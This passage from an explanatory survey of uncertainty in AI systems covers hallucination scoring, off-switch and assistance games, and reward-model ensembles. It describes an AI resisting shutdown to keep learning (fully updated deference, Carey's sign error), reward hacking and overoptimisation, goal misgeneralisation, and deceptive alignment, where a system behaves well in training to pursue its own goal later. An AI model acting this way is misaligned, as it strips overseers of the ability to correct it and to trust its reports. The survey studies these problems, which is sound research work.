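which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

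In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple check in which the model answered twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question when the models were not told how wrong answers would be scored.

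| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

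The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one way of reducing errors. It does not show how much hallucination those scores have caused, because measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, and three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when the 2025 version appeared. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that their scoring does not account for useful hedges such as "I would guess".

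### The leading models in late 2026

Some tests now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, contains difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The top scores rose even though the October 2026 revision removed the questions that most models could answer, which lowered most models' scores.

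The company also reports a hallucination rate, the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Fable 5.1 scores higher if errors are not penalized, by 68 to 59, but Carbon would score higher if each error deducted three points, by about 45 to 2.

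A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On the version of the test before October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. These figures also don't measure calibration in the usual sense, because they record whether a model declined to answer, not whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

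### Bayesian decisions outside the model

The May 2026 *Position* paper accepts that it is "unclear" how useful Bayesian methods are inside language models, a question that had divided the Dagstuhl seminar. Several of its authors, including Andrew Foong, Yingzhen Li and Andrew Gordon Wilson, trained at Cambridge. The paper proposes leaving the language models as they are and putting the Bayesian reasoning into a controller, the software that decides which model or tool to use next, when to stop, and when to ask a person.

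Their main example is a system that writes computer code. One language model writes a function, another finds similar examples, a safety checker looks for risky passages, and a test runner checks whether the code works. The controller keeps only one probability, that the code will pass all its tests. Each message from a component changes this probability by a modified form of Bayes' rule:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(message | outcome)^α

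The controller learns P(message | outcome) from past tasks with known results, and it can treat a model's stated confidence in the same way. If code with a stated confidence of 90% passed only 60% of the time, the controller can use 60% instead. The exponent α, smaller for less reliable sources, reduces the weight of a message.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller initially gives the code a 60% chance of passing, and that the safety checker warns about 10% of code that would pass and 40% of code that would fail. After a warning, the probability of passing falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or 27%. The loss is 10 for delivering faulty code, 4 for handing the task to a programmer, and 1 for running the tests. Delivering the code immediately has an expected loss of 7.3. Running the tests first, and calling the programmer only if they fail, has an expected loss of 1 + 0.73 × 4 = 3.9,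 the lowest of the three options, so the controller runs the tests.

Suppose a second checker, built on the same language model, repeats the warning. If the controller treats the two warnings as independent, the probability falls to 9%. Running the tests then has an expected cost of 4.6, so the controller calls the programmer at once. But if the second checker always copies the first, its warning adds no information. Setting α to 1/2 for both makes the two warnings count as one, and the probability stays at 27%. Papamarkou and colleagues emphasize such dependence because language models share training data, designs and prompts.

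Papamarkou and colleagues respond to three alternative views. They argue that a controller would be useful even if language models themselves became Bayesian, as some researchers still hope, because it has to weigh costs and decide about whole tasks. Others think that good prompts and fixed workflows are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that these work well, especially on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that improving on them requires an explicit Bayesian controller. But they expect the controller to have an advantage in longer, riskier tasks, where uncertainty accumulates. A third group prefers other theories of decision-making, such as reinforcement learning or planning for the worst case, which do not require anyone to specify a prior. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that Bayesian methods put a value on information, so the controller can judge whether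 running another test or asking a person is worth the cost.

Papamarkou and colleagues offer their examples as starting points, not finished algorithms, so their case rests mainly on argument. A convincing test would resemble the one on PILCO, with the same models and tools run once under a Bayesian controller and once under an ordinary workflow. Papamarkou and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure calibration and cost as well as success, and that change the tasks and the tools' reliability partway through. The controller can also be misspecified. If its record of how often the safety checker is right comes from one kind of program, the controller may overestimate the checker's accuracy on another.

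## Can uncertainty about goals keep an AI system correctable?

The Bayesian controller in the coding example assigned a probability to the code passing its tests, but it had no uncertainty about how much a failure mattered, because its designers had fixed the losses in advance. Most of the Cambridge group's work has the same form. PILCO models uncertainty about how the cart will move, but it uses a hand-written formula for the penalty for missing the target.

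Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it is more dangerous for an AI system to be certain about its objective than about the world. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) recalls that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about the world, but kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption works for chess but not for a program that recommends medical treatments, which does not know at the start what patients, families, doctors and insurers prefer. A capable machine that is certain of a slightly wrong objective also has a reason to stop people from correcting it, because it would achieve less of that objective once corrected.

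Uncertainty about an objective makes no difference, however, if nothing can reduce it. A robot that gives an action a 50% chance of being worth 4 and a 50% chance of being worth −2 behaves like one that is certain it is worth 1. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this may be why researchers neglected uncertainty about objectives. The two robots may behave differently if they can learn more about what people want, because the uncertain one may then do better to ask or wait.

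An assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), describes this situation mathematically. A human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. The robot starts with a prior over the possible payoffs and updates it based on what the human does, which can include teaching the robot or answering its questions.

Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty* describes a demonstration by Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley. A robot arm carries a coffee cup high above a table, and a student who fears the cup will break pushes the arm down. If the robot has a fixed objective, the arm returns to its original height as soon as the student lets go. If the robot is uncertain about the objective, it uses the push as evidence of how the student wants the cup carried, and the arm stays low after a single push.

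### The off-switch game

Switching a machine off is the most drastic correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to work out when a robot would allow it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It does not know U, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values, and it can do one of three things:

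- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

Suppose the human knows U and always makes the better choice. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), while the better of the other two options is worth max(average of U, 0), which can never be larger. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

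For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A faultless human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

This advantage exists only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning disabled the robot 30% of the time regardless of U, staying exposed would have an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 1 expected from acting without that risk. The robot would therefore shield itself from lightning but leave the switch alone.

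### How good the human has to be

People make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 only while e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so waiting is better even if the human does only slightly better than a coin toss. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the limit on human error falls to about 0.095. If the robot is certain, the limit is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last result in general, and they do not always regard it as a fault. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

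In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 10, the human allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 4.4 to the robot that is 70% sure, which therefore waits. It is worth 6.8 to the robot that is 95% sure, which acts at once. The human is the same in both cases.

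If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the human's approval rises with the value of the action, and P(override) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait as its uncertainty grows, provided the human can tell good actions from bad ones.

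In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, and an underconfident one was ineffective, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore need to calibrate the robot's uncertainty rather than maximize it, but calibration is much harder to check here because nobody has a record of what people truly wanted.

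Later analyses have kept the main result and clarified its conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that a robot with a good model of an error-prone person's preferences can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. A robot in an assistance game may therefore become less obedient as it learns what the person wants.

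### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. If the human in the worked example errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.7. If the robot could instead disable the switch and discover the true value, that would be worth 6 after subtracting a penalty of 1.

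Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers this a fundamental flaw. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument using the example of an AI that considers three objectives equally likely, where no single outcome does well on all three. The AI starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It concludes that this objective was wrong and assigns a 50% probability to each of the other two.

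Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI could achieve 100 by pursuing the right objective, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising between them. If people would achieve 60 on their own, the AI does better by letting them switch it off. But it could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knew which objective was right, and then achieve nearly 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

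If people want one of the three objectives, they also gain from this resistance, since they get 100 instead of 60. The danger arises when all three are wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI is unsure only whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It can settle the question by asking about colours and office supplies, and then fill the universe with something nobody wanted. As with the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, evidence can only shift the model's belief among the hypotheses it started with.

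Arbital argues that designers could not keep an AI deferential by giving it uncertainty that it could never resolve. Deference depends on human behaviour revealing the right objective, and an AI can learn from any behaviour that reveals it. If behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to defer. It will average over the remaining objectives and pursue the result as if it were a fixed goal.

### A sign error

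An ordinary programming mistake can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the program turns the −50 into +54.

The faulty system is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. But both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of all runs, the program is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average score by 2.5. No run can earn more than 2, so the average score is negative however well the human plays.

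Adding an off switch does not help, since 2 and 54 are also both better than the 0 the system would get for shutting down. The off-switch theorem applies only if the system gives some probability to the action being harmful, and the sign error has ruled that out. The system can therefore be very uncertain, trust the human's judgement completely, and still ignore the instruction.

Carey then considers a system with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky one, which earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will choose a course of action that leaves nobody able to press the switch, if it can find one. Compensating the system for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward even slightly, and fails if avoiding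 it would increase its reward even slightly. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right, because an off switch is meant to work when other safeguards have failed.

Some later work tries to produce deference without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower objective can compensate for a loss on a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above the task, the agent has no incentive to give it up for better task performance. The designers still have to specify correctly what counts as accepting correction.

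### Must the uncertainty end?

Russell replies to Yudkowsky that a well-designed machine would never finish updating. He told Skeptic that its "state of uncertainty about human objectives is permanent". One reason is that preferences change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035, and evidence about what the person wants in 2022 does not settle what they will want in 2035. Because preferences can change, he also sees a danger that a machine might gradually make them easier to satisfy.

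Russell and Yudkowsky responded to each other in the Astral Codex Ten essay. Russell objected that the paperclip example works only if the designers give zero probability to everything else that people might want. With a broad prior, he argued, the AI would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that if the prior excluded people's true objective but included one that gave them 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

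Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop investigating before it is certain. It stops when it expects that further evidence would not be worth the effort of gathering, and it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that under any learning rule people now know how to write, the average of the objectives the AI still considered possible would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did the right thing but still did not accept correction.

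Russell's position requires more than permanent uncertainty. A machine can remain 70% sure forever and still act at once if the human's decision is uninformative, or if it can get the same information more easily elsewhere. Russell has to assume that the machine's prior includes something close to what people want, and that people continue to know things about their wishes that the machine cannot easily find out without them. He also needs a good model of human error because, as he points out, a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

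Yudkowsky has to assume that nobody will write down a good enough prior, and that small errors in the prior lead to disaster once a powerful AI optimises the result. He also has to assume that the AI can keep people away from the switch while it learns. This is plausible for a superintelligence, but much less so for a household robot, which would usually find it easier to ask.

Carey's example supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point that deference based on uncertainty is only as reliable as the prior behind it. It does not show how often priors will be wrong, or by how much. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a model of human wishes that nobody can correct. The off-switch game cannot settle this question because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound.

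### Learning what people want

Inverse reward design applies the idea to objectives that people have already written down. It treats the written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the method with Dragan, Russell and others, discussed it in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

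Suppose a designer who is thinking of grass and gravel gives a robot a penalty of 1 for every step. The robot then comes to a pool of lava, which it can cross in two steps or walk around in six. Read literally, the objective favours crossing. But the designer never thought about lava, so the objective provides no evidence about it and leaves the robot's prior beliefs about lava unchanged.

This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot's prior gives equal probability to crossing being worth an extra +10 or −10, the two average to zero and the robot crosses. It also needs a cautious decision rule, such as choosing the route with the better worst case. The worst-case reward is −12 for crossing and −6 for the detour, so under that rule the robot takes the detour. A robot that could ask the designer would not need the cautious rule, so the rule matters most when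 nobody is available to answer.

Language-model developers more often learn preferences from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability of preferring answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is again the S-shaped function. Bayesian preference learning starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it after each choice. Suppose a system gives equal probability to a user valuing short answers by 2 points over long ones, or long answers by 2 points over short ones. If the user chooses a short answer, the first hypothesis rises to 88%, and a second such choice raises it to 98%. But if the user really wanted accurate answers, and the short ones happened to be accurate, the system has become nearly certain of something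 false.

Active learning can pick the comparisons on which plausible reward functions disagree, as in BALD. This system would learn nothing from a comparison between two short answers. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried this kind of active learning with ensembles of language-model reward models in 2022, but reported negative results. They suspected the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

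Assistance games have also become more practical. According to *The Oversight Game*, a method called AssistanceZero learned to help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This answers some of the doubts about computation, but it does not test the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which the real goal is not among the goals the AI considers.

### Ensembles of reward models

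A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score an AI system's behaviour. Developers then train the system to earn high scores. At first, the system's answers usually improve. If training continues long enough, the system may find answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking.

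If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement could signal an error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), at Cambridge and University College London, tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The table applies each method to three invented answers, subtracting half the variance in the last method.

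| Five scores for one answer | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

If the lone 9 is a mistake, it distorts the average but not the two cautious rules, whereas no rule helps if all five 9s are mistakes.

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true score to compare with, and human ratings take a lot of time and money. Coste and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the much smaller reward models in the ensemble learned from those labels. In one version, the researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

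The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with both kinds of labels, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

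Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers considerably worse. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the system trained on the average score, but by only about 20% when the score included a penalty for variance. The system trained on the average had apparently moved towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

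### When every member makes the same mistake

The Cambridge experiment used artificial labels. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google used data from human raters and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text that each model saw. For each of three tasks, they then turned each language model into five reward models, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models of each size per task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

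On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with human raters on an average of 71.4% of the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers.

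The choice of ensemble members therefore mattered. In one test, reward models selected among Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original system. It scored the selected summary higher in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. These results may be too favourable, since the larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those judgements revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

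Even the most varied ensembles missed some errors completely. In the human data for helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so the ensemble did not reveal a problem.

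Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about close decisions but can extrapolate the same way far from their training data. If human raters slightly prefer longer summaries, every reward model may learn that longer is better. The language model can then write summaries far longer than any the raters saw, and all the reward models will give them high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues expect that Monte Carlo dropout may fail the same way.

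More recent work has mostly tried to get the benefits of an ensemble with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three outputs in place of three full reward models, and reports less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews related methods, including ensembles that train only small corrections to a shared model and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. These methods make ensembles more practical, but many rely on shared pretraining, which was the weaker option in the Google experiments.

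*Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* argues that uncertainty about human values is neither aleatoric nor epistemic in the usual sense. Human values have no correct labels from which a model could learn the noise. Disagreement between similarly trained models measures how reliably the training leads to one answer, but not whether it was the right training. For example, five reward models may all infer that raters prefer long summaries, even though the raters chose them only because they happened to be more complete.

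Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that represent how far an answer is from the human judgements, and cite a 2005 method by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani for learning preferences with Gaussian processes. That distance would still depend on the kernel, the function that measures how similar two answers are. If the kernel compares only their topics, a summary ten times the normal length will count as familiar.

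## What can uncertainty estimates reveal about wrong goals and deception?

The reward models in the Google experiment all gave high scores to overlong summaries, so their agreement hid a shared mistake. The usefulness of an uncertainty estimate also depends on the cause of the failure when AI systems act on their own. Suppose a coding assistant states 95% confidence that a program is secure, but it has a serious flaw. The table gives three possible explanations.

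| Failure | What happened | Could low confidence have warned the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The program relies on a library that was missing from the training data | Yes, if the assistant's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The assistant learned to write programs that pass tests, and in training those programs were also secure | Only if the assistant represents doubt about its goal |
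| Deception | The assistant found the flaw and concealed it | Only if the assistant reports its real estimate |

### Unfamiliar inputs

The training data leave the answer open for an unfamiliar library, as they do for the cat on the dog website, so epistemic uncertainty should be high. But the usual estimates of it can fail where people need them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict the results of actions. When the actions resembled those in the training data, the networks' disagreement tracked their errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68. For random actions the correlation was 0.03, too small to conclude that disagreement indicated error.

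Young proves that disagreement between networks can vanish while the uncertainty remains. In the earlier example of a hidden bit that the training data do not reveal, networks that forecast as well as possible all give 50%. Because they agree, the usual calculation wrongly counts their uncertainty as noise. Young also analyses networks that fit one data set exactly. Their disagreement is left over from their random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance between the networks even though the data stay the same.

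### Two goals that fit the same training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a system that keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and co-author David Krueger were then at Cambridge. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game where an agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

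"Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues describe how an observer could infer an agent's goal R from its path τ with Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one half for each goal. Both goals predict the same path on every training level, so the posterior is still one half after 100,000 levels. Then the agent runs past a coin. If an agent that seeks coins would do that 2% of the time and one that seeks to move right would do it 80% of the time, the probability of "move right" rises to 98%.

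The observer's doubt during training depends on the prior. If the prior makes "move right" nine times as likely as "reach the coin" because it is simpler, the posterior stays at 90% even though no evidence favors that goal. Neural networks seem to have a similar bias, since Langosco and colleagues expect them to learn whichever goal is easier. The agents behaved the same way across random seeds, so an ensemble would probably have agreed on running past the coin.

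Two components of the same agent learned different goals, but neither goal was to reach the coin, so even their disagreement did not reveal the intended goal. One component chose actions, and the other estimated how much reward would follow. The second gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, instead of staying beside it.

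Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.01 points on average, which training might never correct, but its regret on that level is the full 10. The paper proves that a wrong goal can survive training that nearly maximises the average score, but not training that nearly minimises the worst expected regret. In simple simulated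 worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret. They also need a source of levels in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and the designers of a real system may not know what such a level would look like.

### Asking for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty could help the CoinRun agent avoid pursuing the wrong goal. Whenever the agent's uncertainty about what to do next passed a threshold, it asked for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They tried five ways to measure that uncertainty.

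All five did better than never asking, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after making its mistake. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, presumably because some requests came early enough to help. Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual observations, which did about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, they trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. A real developer could not do this, but it shows what information was available. The controller given the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never otherwise. The controller given only the agent's internal representation of the image called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges.

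Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation did not include the coin. In training, the agent could earn full reward without noticing it. If they are right, no uncertainty estimate computed from that representation could have revealed that the coin was in the wrong place. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for deciding when to ask an expert for help. Its agents have no contact with the expert during training, so they have to make that decision in conditions they have not practised.

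### Training networks to disagree

Several groups have trained the networks in an ensemble to differ, instead of relying on random starting points. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already have a drain in the chest, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. Every network in an ordinary ensemble may learn this and then miss patients who have not yet had a drain fitted.

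Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network normally, then train a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from elsewhere. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the second network's loss includes a penalty for agreement on each unlabelled example:

−log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If both are 99% sure of the same label, the penalty is 3.9. If they are 99% sure of opposite labels, it is 0.02. The second network can therefore do well only by finding another pattern that fits the labelled data.

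In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images. A network trained the ordinary way was right 12.3% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. With the new method, the better of the two networks was right 90.2% of the time. On tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data, cancer detection accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when the method used unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from other hospitals.

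The method also improved the uncertainty estimates. On images of unfamiliar objects, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often gave probabilities above 90%, while most of the new ensembles' probabilities were below 70%. But if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the second network can also take a shortcut. It can learn to recognise which images are unlabelled and give different answers on those, without learning anything new about the task.

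Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs to make nearly independent predictions on unlabelled examples. They request labels for the examples on which the outputs differ most, and keep the most accurate output. In tests where a misleading feature perfectly matched the right answer during training, this method did better with four such labels than two other methods did with 128.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to goals in the game *CoinRun*, using a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what it should pursue, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 new levels.

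| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Agent with standard training | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Agent told by a person which hypothesis is right | 71.7% |

The simple program's score measures how often the coin happened to be on its path. Armstrong and colleagues' best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, although they present the problem as solved. More generally, one bit of human advice was valuable once the agent had two hypotheses to choose between. As in the dispute over the off-switch game, asking people helps only if one of the agent's hypotheses is close to what they want.

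### The argument for deceptive alignment

A deceptive system has the right answer among its hypotheses and may even consider it the most likely. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary training could produce such a system. They consider a trained system that searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one its developers reward. If the system understands that poor scores will lead the developers to modify it, it has a reason to score well until the threat has passed.

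In their example, a robot moves around a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to visit corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its objective, and it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can visit B in the other three. A robot that plans ahead therefore does what the developers want during training so that it can pursue its own objective afterwards.

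Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour. The system's objective must extend beyond the next modification. It must know that it is being selected for something and have some idea of what. It must expect the threat of modification to end. They point out that a Bayesian prior should always give some probability to the present situation ending, so a system could meet the last condition without specific evidence.

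"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates whether the conditions for deception are possible from whether they are likely, and describes its analysis as speculative. One reason to expect deception is that a system may learn what its developers want before training has changed the system's own objective. Good behaviour would then remove most of the pressure for further change. However, looking for chances to defect takes computation that an honest system could spend on the task. It is also unclear when training would produce objectives that cover what happens after the system is modified.

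The robot in this example knows which corner its developers want and when training ends, so it is not uncertain about anything that matters to them. Being unsure whether training had ended would not necessarily make it safe. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a robot that could not tell one run from another might still do best by sometimes going to B at random. A system might also wait for an opportunity too rare to come up in training.

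### What a calibration test can miss

A calibration test compares a system's stated confidence with outcomes in the cases that somebody checks. Suppose a system behaves deceptively on one query in a million. The probability that a test of 100,000 random queries contains no such case is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A developer would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of including one. A service that handles ten million queries a day would receive about ten every day.

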